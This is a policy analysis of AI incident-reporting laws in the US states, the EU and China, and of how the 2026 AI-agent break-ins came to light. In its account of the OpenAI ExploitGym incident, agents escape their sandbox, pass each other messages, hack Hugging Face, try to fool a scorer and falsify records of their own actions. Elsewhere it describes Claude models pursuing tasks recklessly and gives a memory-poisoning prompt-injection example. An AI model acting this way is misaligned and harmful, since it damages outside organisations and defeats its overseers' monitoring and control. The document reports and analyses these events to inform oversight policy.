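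As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident reporting duties on developers. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. On 19 November Trahan released a revised summary in which the federal rules would be a minimum and more protective state laws would survive, but the full text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The federal definition of an incident is already broader than California's, so the change would matter more to a state that wanted to go further than the federal rules, for instance by requiring reports of near misses.

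The bill's prospects are uncertain. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with a second referral to the science committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That may help the version that lets stronger state laws survive.

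The bill grew out of a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act, released in June. That draft included protections for whistleblowers, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that the July bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The omission matters particularly for incident reporting, because the company decides whether an event meets the definition, and often only its employees could know that it decided wrongly.

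### Four events under three definitions

The four invented events below show how the definitions would probably apply. In each case, the developer is large enough for every definition to cover it, and nobody has been hurt so far.

| Event | California | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider steals the weights of a finished model | No | Yes | Yes |
| During a security test, a model leaves its sandbox and enters another company's systems | Probably not, unless it deceived the developer | Probably, as loss of control | Probably, unless the research exemption applies |
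| An engineer copies a checkpoint to an unapproved laptop | No | Probably, if the model is past 10^26 operations | Only if the breach is serious |
| Twenty checkpoints cannot be located | No | Not without signs of access or theft | Not without signs of a serious breach |

The California column is a reasonable first guess at which events developers must report in New York and Illinois, but a lawyer would have to check the wording of each state's reporting triggers.

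The sandbox escape is the hardest to classify. Under California's law, it could be reportable if the model hid what it was doing from the developer's monitoring in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law's exception for tests might not apply, because it covers only tests designed to provoke deception, and this one was designed to measure hacking skill.

Whether a developer must report a model's escape from its sandbox under the FRONTIER Act depends on what "loss of control" means. The bill does not define the term, and neither would any of the three sets of rules it requires within 180 days. Suppose an engineer notices the escape after ten minutes and stops the job. On a narrow reading, the developer never lost control, because it could stop the model as soon as it tried, but on a broad reading, it lost control when the model left the sandbox. OpenAI's framework describes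 loss of control as an inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, but includes evading the controls of a developer or user, which would probably cover the escape.

If an engineer copies a checkpoint to a laptop, whether the developer must report it depends on the word "unauthorized" in the bill. The engineer may have had permission to read the checkpoint but not to move it. The bill covers exfiltration as well as access, so a copy outside the approved systems probably counts even if the company owns the laptop. Read literally, the bill would also require a federal report when an employee opens a weights file without permission, even if the employee copies nothing.

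None of the definitions covers the missing checkpoints, because each describes an act by a person or a model. An inventory gap doesn't show whether someone deleted the files without recording it or took them. Under the American rules for dangerous viruses and bacteria, a laboratory must report a loss when it cannot account for a sample, even if nobody suspects theft. Applying such a rule to every checkpoint would produce many reports about untidy storage. It would be more reasonable for finished models and helpful-only variants, which are fewer and more dangerous.

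### How broad should the definition be?

The Frontier Model Forum wants definitions of reportable events to be specific enough for every company to apply in the same way, tied to concrete thresholds or kinds of harm, and written with input from the companies that will have to report. Otherwise, it argues, developers will interpret the rules differently and nobody will be able to compare the results.

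The FRONTIER Act does not define "loss of control." If the phrase covers every case in which a model evades a user's control, it might include a coding assistant that ignores an instruction to stop and deletes some files. If a developer's agents attempted a million tasks a day and exceeded their permissions in one of every 100,000, the developer would have to file ten reports a day, or 3,650 a year. A developer with poor monitoring would file fewer reports than a careful one and might look safer.

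The Forum would leave near misses to voluntary sharing. It says the first year of its members' sharing agreement led to concrete safety improvements at those companies, but its brief gives no examples. So far the sharing has been a pilot among the six members, and the Forum is still exploring how to share with governments. A company could therefore report a near miss to its five competitors in the Forum without telling any public authority.

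The argument for broad triggers is that a report is most useful before any harm occurs. If a government learns about stolen weights on the first day, it can warn other developers about the method and look for the thief. By the time someone uses the model in an attack, the copy may have spread. ARI's August 2026 proposal, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would require developers to report safety incidents promptly, partly so that a report could prompt a government examination of the company. The prospect of an examination makes reports more useful to the government, but it also gives a developer a reason to classify a borderline event as too minor to report.

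A reporting trigger can be precise without being narrow, though much of this dispute treats the two as the same. California's trigger for stolen weights is narrow but hard to apply, because the developer has to trace an injury back to a copy it cannot see. The FRONTIER Act's version is broad but fairly clear, since the developer can often tell from access logs whether someone took the weights. The Act's trigger for loss of control is broad and vague. Lawmakers could meet the Forum's demand for precision without waiting for someone to get hurt, for example by requiring a report whenever weights leave the developer's approved systems or a model enters a computer system without the owner's consent. Smaller escapes that the developer contains could go into a periodic summary.

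Exemptions for testing can also make a definition too narrow. The AI Kill Switch Act, a rival House bill, covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and only systems that companies offer to others. (Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system, or trying to make it misbehave, to find its weaknesses.) The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, that break-in began during an internal test of an unreleased model, so the bill would apparently not have covered it on either count. Some exemption is necessary, or developers would have to report every successful attack by their own testers. A better exemption would cover what happens inside the test but stop applying once the model gets out.

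ARI suggests that each developer's safety framework set the triggers for notifying federal authorities, while the government sets minimum standards for the frameworks and updates them regularly. This would let definitions change faster than a statute can. If the minimum standards were loose, though, two companies could have different triggers for the same event, which is the inconsistency the Forum warns about.

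### Definitions for AI agents

AI agents make it harder to say what the incident is. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues consulted 23 academic and industry experts about how to report attacks on AI agents. They suggest that their way of describing an agent could also work for incidents the agent itself causes, and mention the recent break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models.

An incident with a simple chatbot may consist of one question and one harmful answer, but an agent's incident develops over many steps that can each look harmless. For example, an agent might read a web page containing hidden instructions, save a note about them in its memory, and a week later send a confidential file to a stranger because of that note. Under a definition that covers only the last step, this would count as a mistake with a file, and the attack would be missed. The company may also have lost the evidence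 by the time the attack is discovered. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, and that a compromise planted bit by bit may take longer than that to discover.

Another difficulty is that an agent often works through a user's account, so everything it opens may look authorised. Whether its access was "unauthorized" depends on what the user asked for, which the account's permissions do not show. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend recording what an agent was allowed to do, what it did, who gave it the task, and whose identity it used for each tool. Without such records, the developer may be unable to tell whether an event meets the legal definition.

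A group of agents can also cause an incident even when each one works as its designers intended. The American definitions refer to "a frontier model", which fits one misbehaving model better than a harmful interaction between several. If some of the agents run on models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, it may be unclear whether the law applies.

Security reports usually cover harm that an outside attacker does to the company running the system, whereas safety reports cover harm that the system does to others. A model that escapes its developer's sandbox and breaks into another company fits neither category well, because the developer is both a victim of the escape and responsible for the attacker. A company with separate response plans for AI safety and cybersecurity would be safest sending such an event to both teams at once.

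Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that a compromised agent could alter the logs, and that an attacker who knows the reporting rules could design an attack to fall outside them. The precise triggers that the Forum wants would make such an attack easier to design, because the attacker would know which thresholds to stay below. A general duty to report any other event of similar seriousness would make it harder, though companies would again have to interpret that duty themselves.

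## How fast a report is due, what it contains and who receives it

Once a developer decides that an event is reportable, it has between one hour and 15 days to tell an authority, depending on the law and the kind of event. California's *SB 53* (2025) is in force. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect the same day, but large developers have until 2028 to publish a safety framework, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would add a federal deadline.

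The Safety & Security Chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out the European deadlines. In China, general rules on reporting network security incidents have applied since November 2025 to any company that runs a network, including AI developers.

| Rules | Report due within | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | Discovering the critical safety incident |
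| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it |
| Illinois, from 2027 | 72 hours | Learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred |
| All three states, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Discovering that risk |
| EU code: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Becoming aware that the developer's model was involved |
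| EU code: serious cybersecurity breach, including stolen weights | 5 days | As above |
| EU code: a death | 10 days | As above |
| EU code: serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | As above |
| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | No clock yet, because the bill is pending |
| China: critical infrastructure | 1 hour | Discovering or learning of the incident |
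| China: most other companies | 4 hours | As above |

The EU gives developers twice as long to report a death as to report the theft of model weights. This makes sense if the deadlines reflect how much an early warning could help, since officials can still alert other companies after a break-in.

METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, notes that companies that declined to sign the EU code, such as Meta, have to show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. The Act requires reports "without undue delay" but sets no specific number of days.

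The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline replaced a 15-day deadline in an earlier draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. The Chinese deadlines are much shorter, but they apply only to incidents above a certain severity. One test of severity is a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000), and it is unclear whether a developer suffers a direct loss when a thief copies a file and leaves the original.

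Companies had promised little of this voluntarily. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Anthropic had promised to notify the US government when a model's capabilities called for stronger protections, but that promise did not cover incidents. The Chinese developer Z.ai told the institute that it had a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies about specific risks.

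### When the clock starts

California's reporting deadline runs from when a developer discovers a "critical safety incident", and the theft of model weights counts as one only after someone is hurt. The 24-hour rule also covers only critical safety incidents. Read literally, it doesn't require a developer to warn anyone that a thief is about to hurt people with its model, though most companies would presumably call the police anyway.

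New York and Illinois copied California's injury condition but count the deadline from when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, so the developer cannot wait until it is certain. New York's act also mentions a formal determination, and a company might argue that it can wait until it has made one. The Illinois act does not mention a determination. From January, a developer whose models run in all three states will have to meet the 72-hour deadline, so California's 15-day deadline will matter much less.

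The EU code requires a report even if a developer only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm. Weekends probably count toward the deadline, because the code specifies business days for other duties but not for this one.

An alert alone does not start any of these clocks, so a slow investigation can delay a report. Developers should therefore log when each staff member saw each piece of evidence. Without that log, it would be hard to show that a report was on time.

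### First notice, updates and final report

The Frontier Model Forum objects that short deadlines produce unreliable reports. Three days after a break-in, staff may still be working out which machines the intruder reached. A company that has to file by then may send a guess, or a report too cautious to be useful. Some early reports will also be false alarms, as a report about the missing disks at Los Alamos would have been.

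A first notice need not contain an analysis. A developer can write "Our newest model's weights have probably left the company, and we don't yet know how" in a minute, and that is enough for an authority to start warning others.

The EU code has developers report in stages. The first report covers seven of the code's nine items, leaving out the root-cause analysis and any patterns found in monitoring. Developers give what they know and record what they are still missing. While the incident remains unresolved, they send an update at least every four weeks. They send a final report, which includes the root cause, within 60 days of resolving the incident. One series of reports can cover several similar incidents that happen close together. The Chinese rules also let a company that hasn't yet found the cause send the basic facts first, with a full review due within 30 days of dealing with the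 incident.

None of these rules demands a root-cause analysis in three days, though the Forum's objection would be a good argument against one that did. OpenAI and Anthropic, both Forum members, approved of the Illinois measure, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*.

The American state laws have the opposite weakness. They require a brief notice, and a developer that learns more "may" file an amended report but doesn't have to, so the authority might never find out what caused the incident. California also has the longest deadline, 15 days, though the notice could be as short as three sentences.

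### What a useful report contains

A report under SB 53 must give the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. New York and Illinois require nearly the same information. The table compares these requirements with what an official would need to act.

| A useful report gives | State laws | EU code | Where the developer can find it |
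|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | The date | Start and end dates; the chain of events | Access logs; run record |
| Model version | Not required | The model involved | Weight inventory |
| Assets affected | Not required | No separate item | Weight inventory |
| Harm | Only enough to show that the event qualifies | The harm and who suffered it | Victims, police and the press |
| Cause | Not required | Root-cause analysis, in a later report | Access logs; run record |
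| Corrective action | Not required | What the developer has done, plans to do and recommends to authorities | The response team's notes; weight inventory, to check the other copies |

In a report of stolen weights, the most serious gap is under "assets affected". The stolen model could be a full checkpoint, a helpful-only variant or an ordinary serving copy, and the first two are more useful to a thief. With an up-to-date inventory, the developer could identify the stolen files within minutes.

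If the report includes the hash from the inventory, police who find a suspicious file can check for a match, provided the thief hasn't altered the file.

When the model itself breaks out, the run record and transcripts are more useful than the inventory, because they show what the model was supposed to do and what it did instead. The EU code requires developers to keep such documentation for at least five years.

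### A theft from the first email to the final report

Suppose the stranger's email about a model for sale on a hacking forum arrives on Monday 1 March 2027. The model has a trillion parameters, and the developer limits outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day.

| When | What happens | California | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March, 09:00 | The email arrives | No clock | No clock |
| 1 March, 14:00 | A sample from the seller matches the developer's newest model, rounded to 4 bits | No clock, because nobody is hurt | Five-day clock starts |
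| 1 March, 19:00 | Logs show that one account sent out 500 gigabytes between 5 January and 23 February; staff disable it and preserve the logs | Nothing due | Nothing due yet |
| 5 March | Staff still don't know how the thief got the account's password | Nothing due | Developer files its first report, a day early |
| 2 April, then every four weeks | The investigation continues | Nothing due | Update due |
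| 10 May | German police find that an attacker used the model to sabotage a factory, badly burning a worker | 15-day clock starts | 15-day clock for serious harm to health starts |
| 25 May | The developer confirms the police findings | First report due | Report on the injury due |
| 30 June | The developer finishes its security fixes | Amended report optional | Incident counts as resolved |
| 29 August | The developer completes its review | Nothing due | Final report due |

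EU officials learn of the theft on the fifth day. California officials may not learn of it until 25 May, 85 days after the sample matched. Reports to New York and Illinois would be due by 13 May, three days after the call from the police. If the police had also warned that the attacker was about to attack again, the 24-hour rule would apply. If Congress had passed the FRONTIER Act, a federal report would have been due in the first week of March, because that bill does not require an injury.

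The inventory is most useful at 14:00 on the first day, when staff need a registered model to compare with the sample. It cannot show which copy the thief read, because all copies of the same version are identical. Staff have to use the logs for that, and a developer that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the records of the first weeks of the theft.

The thief still has the model on 30 June, but the EU code treats an incident as resolved once the developer has repaired the harm, where possible, and has assessed and reduced the remaining risk. Any stricter definition would keep every weight theft open indefinitely, because nobody can recall the copy. If someone uses the same copy to hurt another person, the developer may have to start again with a new first report.

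### Who receives reports and what they can do

Developers send California reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services and New York reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Illinois requires them to notify both the state emergency management agency and the attorney general. In the EU, reports go to the Commission's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities. After the factory attack, the developer would file with at least five bodies. All three states can let developers follow an equally strict federal rule instead, though developers would still have to send New York a copy of each report.

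*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, identifies the triage of incident reports as one of the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. It also concludes that the state still has to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the study's contributors has since joined the emergency services office.

All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. Officials may pass reports to other parts of government, but in California and Illinois they must first weigh the risks to trade secrets and security. The AI Act protects confidential information in the EU, and the code adds that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. These protections should make developers more candid. However, a competitor with the same security flaw will hear about the report only if an official decides to warn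 the company, and none of the three state laws requires officials to do so.

SB 53 does not let the emergency services office demand more details or stop a model. In a September order, Governor Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and require a kill switch, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reported that the resulting recommendations, released on 18 November, would widen incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

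The European Commission already has stronger powers under the AI Act. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model. Under the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, state attorneys general could opt in to receive reports. Regulators couldn't control a stolen copy of a model through their powers over the developer, but they could keep the developer from training or releasing another model on the same insecure systems.

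The maximum penalty for not reporting is $1 million per violation in California. In New York, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026) gives the same figures for Illinois. In California and New York, these penalties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, although smaller frontier developers also have to report.

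A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 53 minutes. In the EU, the same company could be fined up to $300 million, because the limit is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the FRONTIER Act, failing to report for a month could cost it $30 million, at $1 million a day. Wilfully defying an emergency order could lead to up to ten years in prison, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill.

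No authority appears to have published a count of the reports it has received, and many countries may have received none. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it examined, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

California's first anonymised summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's follows in 2028 and Illinois's by 2029. A count of zero in California's first summary would be hard to interpret, because a developer could have lost its weights that year without having to report the loss.

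## How the AI break-ins of 2026 came to light

The new reporting rules had an early test in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the break-in first, without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI acknowledged its part five days later. California officials later said that state law had not required a report. Anthropic, Meta and Google went on to disclose break-ins by their own models.

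### The warnings OpenAI had before July 11

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can hack, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date | What happened | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission | Around this time, an OpenAI team sees forbidden internet access and agents leaving each other messages |
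| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about agents in the research network | Staff trace the activity to ExploitGym; those on call advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal software service | Staff take the service offline and rebuild it; hacking tests resume on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and stops it |
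| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | The next day, OpenAI asks as a customer whether its own data are affected |
| 19 July | A security tool raises an alert about activity inside OpenAI | Staff investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | The two companies compare evidence and find the connection |
| 21 July | | OpenAI tells the public |

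OpenAI took 55 days from the unauthorised internet access in May to link its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that staff had seen the agents' improvised message board in May and June, but the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know about it. They repaired the software and let the hacking tests resume. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some of these early signals could have led to a faster response.

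OpenAI (2026) said in its 21 July announcement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the 19 July alert, but that alert concerned OpenAI's own network. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI noticed the hacking only well after the threat had been contained and someone had alerted the FBI. The July announcement also left out the May and June warnings, which OpenAI described in August.

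Hugging Face found the intrusion with its own monitoring and reported it to law enforcement. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company did not know which model the attacker had used. It had a record of more than 17,000 actions but no way to see who had started the agents. OpenAI could see who had started them, but did not know that its agents had attacked anyone. The two companies were in contact from 17 July, but for three days neither realised that they were dealing with the same incident.

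A less capable victim than Hugging Face might not have noticed the attack. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct it in hours instead of days. It had to switch to an open-weight model because commercial models refused to process the attack data. OpenAI's agents had also used four accounts on four other services, and OpenAI said it was notifying the services' owners.

Finding every copy of the models took time too. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack and locked down the weights. On 29 July they found another checkpoint from the same family still in use and shut it down. An up-to-date weight inventory, linked to the run records, should have listed that checkpoint on the first day.

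### What METR could investigate

OpenAI invited two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour, and they spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

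OpenAI first said, in July, that the agents were after the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer. A report filed within three days would probably have given the wrong motive, which supports the EU code's later deadline for reporting the root cause.

The investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, a period set by OpenAI, and almost all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. It did not cover the observations in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own network, or how well OpenAI had investigated and responded. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that it was still an open question what OpenAI knew and when.

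METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR says these removals left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. It also acknowledges that worries about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. OpenAI twice extended the original two-day visit, the second time to provide more complete data after METR had pointed out gaps.

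### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic went back through its old tests after OpenAI's announcement, McKerchar notes in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations. All three involved a test environment run by Irregular, an outside company that evaluates models. Anthropic published the results on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. It is unclear how long before the review the break-ins happened.

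On 9 September, Anthropic published a closer study of these incidents and a fourth one. In all four, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had dismissed evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, this contradicted the company's explanation in July. Like OpenAI, Anthropic had published its first account quickly and had to correct it.

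Anthropic also agreed to an investigation by METR, with wider access than METR had at OpenAI. The investigators may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with them. The first agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended.

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so a check for accidental connections would not have caught it.

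Meta disclosed a similar break-in within days of OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Mission Local reported that Reuters had also connected OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

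| Incident | Happened | Who noticed, and when | Whom they told | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | Hugging Face told law enforcement; OpenAI told Hugging Face | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| OpenAI agents and a German website | May | Unclear | Unclear | Later, from Reuters |
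| Claude at three organisations | Before the July review | Anthropic, in late July | Unclear | 30 July |
| Fourth Claude incident | Unclear | Anthropic; date unclear | Unclear | 9 September |
| Claude in a UK government test | By 4 August | UK AI Security Institute, by 4 August | Unclear | August |
| Meta's model | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | By August |
| Google's Gemini | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | September |

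The many gaps exist partly because disclosure is voluntary and each company chooses which dates to give. A mandatory report with a fixed set of questions would at least make the incidents comparable. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cautioned that silence from other developers, including Meta and Google DeepMind, did not mean they had had no incidents. Meta and Google both confirmed incidents within about two months.

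### Did the law require a report?

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The Next Web, citing Politico, reported that the Anthropic and Meta incidents did not trigger the law either.

Because nobody was hurt, the law's only trigger that might apply is deception of the developer. KQED wrote that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a hacking test probably falls outside the exclusion. They consider the trigger's last condition, a materially higher catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet.

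They were writing in July, before the best evidence of deception was public. METR later found that agents had tried to falsify the records of their own actions and had succeeded in places, on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and lawyers could disagree about whether that counts as subverting the developer's monitoring. OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it revealed no materially higher risk. METR published its findings 16 days after Snow's statement, and it is unclear whether the office has revisited the question.

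Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents, so the deception trigger probably does not cover them. Too little is public about the UK, Meta and Google incidents to tell whether it covers those.

None of the companies is publicly known to have filed a report with California anyway, but reports are confidential, so some may have done so. OpenAI said it had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities, but did not say which ones or what it told them. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

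If the EU code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches applied here, OpenAI's report would have been due on 25 July. It is also unknown whether OpenAI, Anthropic or the others filed one.

A faster deadline would not have helped much in the Hugging Face case, because the delay came before the reporting period began. Even under New York's 72-hour rule, a report would have been due on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly. A duty to report serious near misses might have started the 72 hours on 5 July, when staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. The report would then have been due on 8 July, three days before the break-in. An authority might not have acted in time, but filing the report would have required someone at OpenAI to collect what different teams already knew.

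### California's lawsuit

A coalition of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 4 August (Iowa Attorney General, 2026), and Alabama opened an investigation later that month. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November.

The suit claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke California's law against unfair and deceptive business practices, and it does not depend on the incident-reporting rules. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The warnings of 27 June and 5 July will probably be important evidence for that claim.

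Bonta wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the practices the suit challenges, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had added.

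Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. In July, OpenAI had mentioned only "a small number of cases" in which its models used other people's accounts. The two statements may refer to different things, but there is no public list of the incidents to check them against. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has tested these allegations.

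If they are true, the state struggled to get basic facts even with a subpoena. The brief notice SB 53 requires would not have supplied many of those facts either.

### The European Commission and the research exemption

The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

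The Commission also wants to know how many incidents there were, whether they affected European organisations, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessments. If Reuters is right, the hijacked German website would be one European case. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that each company received two requests and that the replies arrived on 24 November, 18 weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

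Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* that formal investigations could begin in December or January. The Commission has officially said only that it is assessing the replies.

The main legal obstacle is the AI Act's exemption for research before release, which some lawyers say puts these tests outside the Commission's authority. Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission could respond that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. On that view, a developer may run a dangerous experiment under the exemption but must still foresee that it might harm others.

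The facts may weaken the case for exempting OpenAI. Some of the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's July announcement described only the other model as unreleased. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, it is harder to describe as a research prototype. If the lawyers' reading prevails, however, a developer would be accountable when a released model breaks into a company but might not be when a more powerful unreleased model does.

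### Logs that had to be searched afterwards

Anthropic's review found only three such incidents among 141,006 test runs. If each involved a single run, someone who checked 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding any of them, and would have had to check about 89,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Spot checks are therefore a poor way to find break-ins, and developers need software that examines every run as it happens.

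OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. Staff had also investigated the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, and testing continued both times.

The logs were partly unreliable and missed a small part of the agents' activity. METR worked from about 1,300 long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that often made mistakes. Many of OpenAI's agents shared one set of credentials for the software service they misused, so no one could tell from that account's log alone which agent had done what. The falsified transcripts had to be checked against a second record.

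Another company's logs can serve as a second record. OpenAI and Hugging Face confirmed the connection on 20 July because the credentials OpenAI had found matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI's server name also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. If a common body had received technical details from both companies, it might have found the match sooner.

METR wants AI companies to log all such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, The Decoder reports. METR would prefer independent researchers to lead those investigations, or at least review them. The investigators would also need access to records from the weeks before an incident, since the first warnings at OpenAI came in May.

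## What incident reporting achieved in aviation, medicine and other sectors

Some OpenAI staff saw agents misusing the company's network weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, but the leaders who handled a later warning did not know what those staff had seen. A similar failure in US aviation in 1974 led to the reporting system that people most often propose copying for AI. Nuclear power, medicine, cyber security and self-driving cars have their own reporting systems. The evidence that reporting prevents harm is weaker than reporting's reputation suggests, and the best evidence comes from laws on stolen personal data.

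### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountaintop. All 92 people on board died, according to Hooey's *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (2021). The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots about the incident, but NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that there was no system for sharing the details with other airlines.

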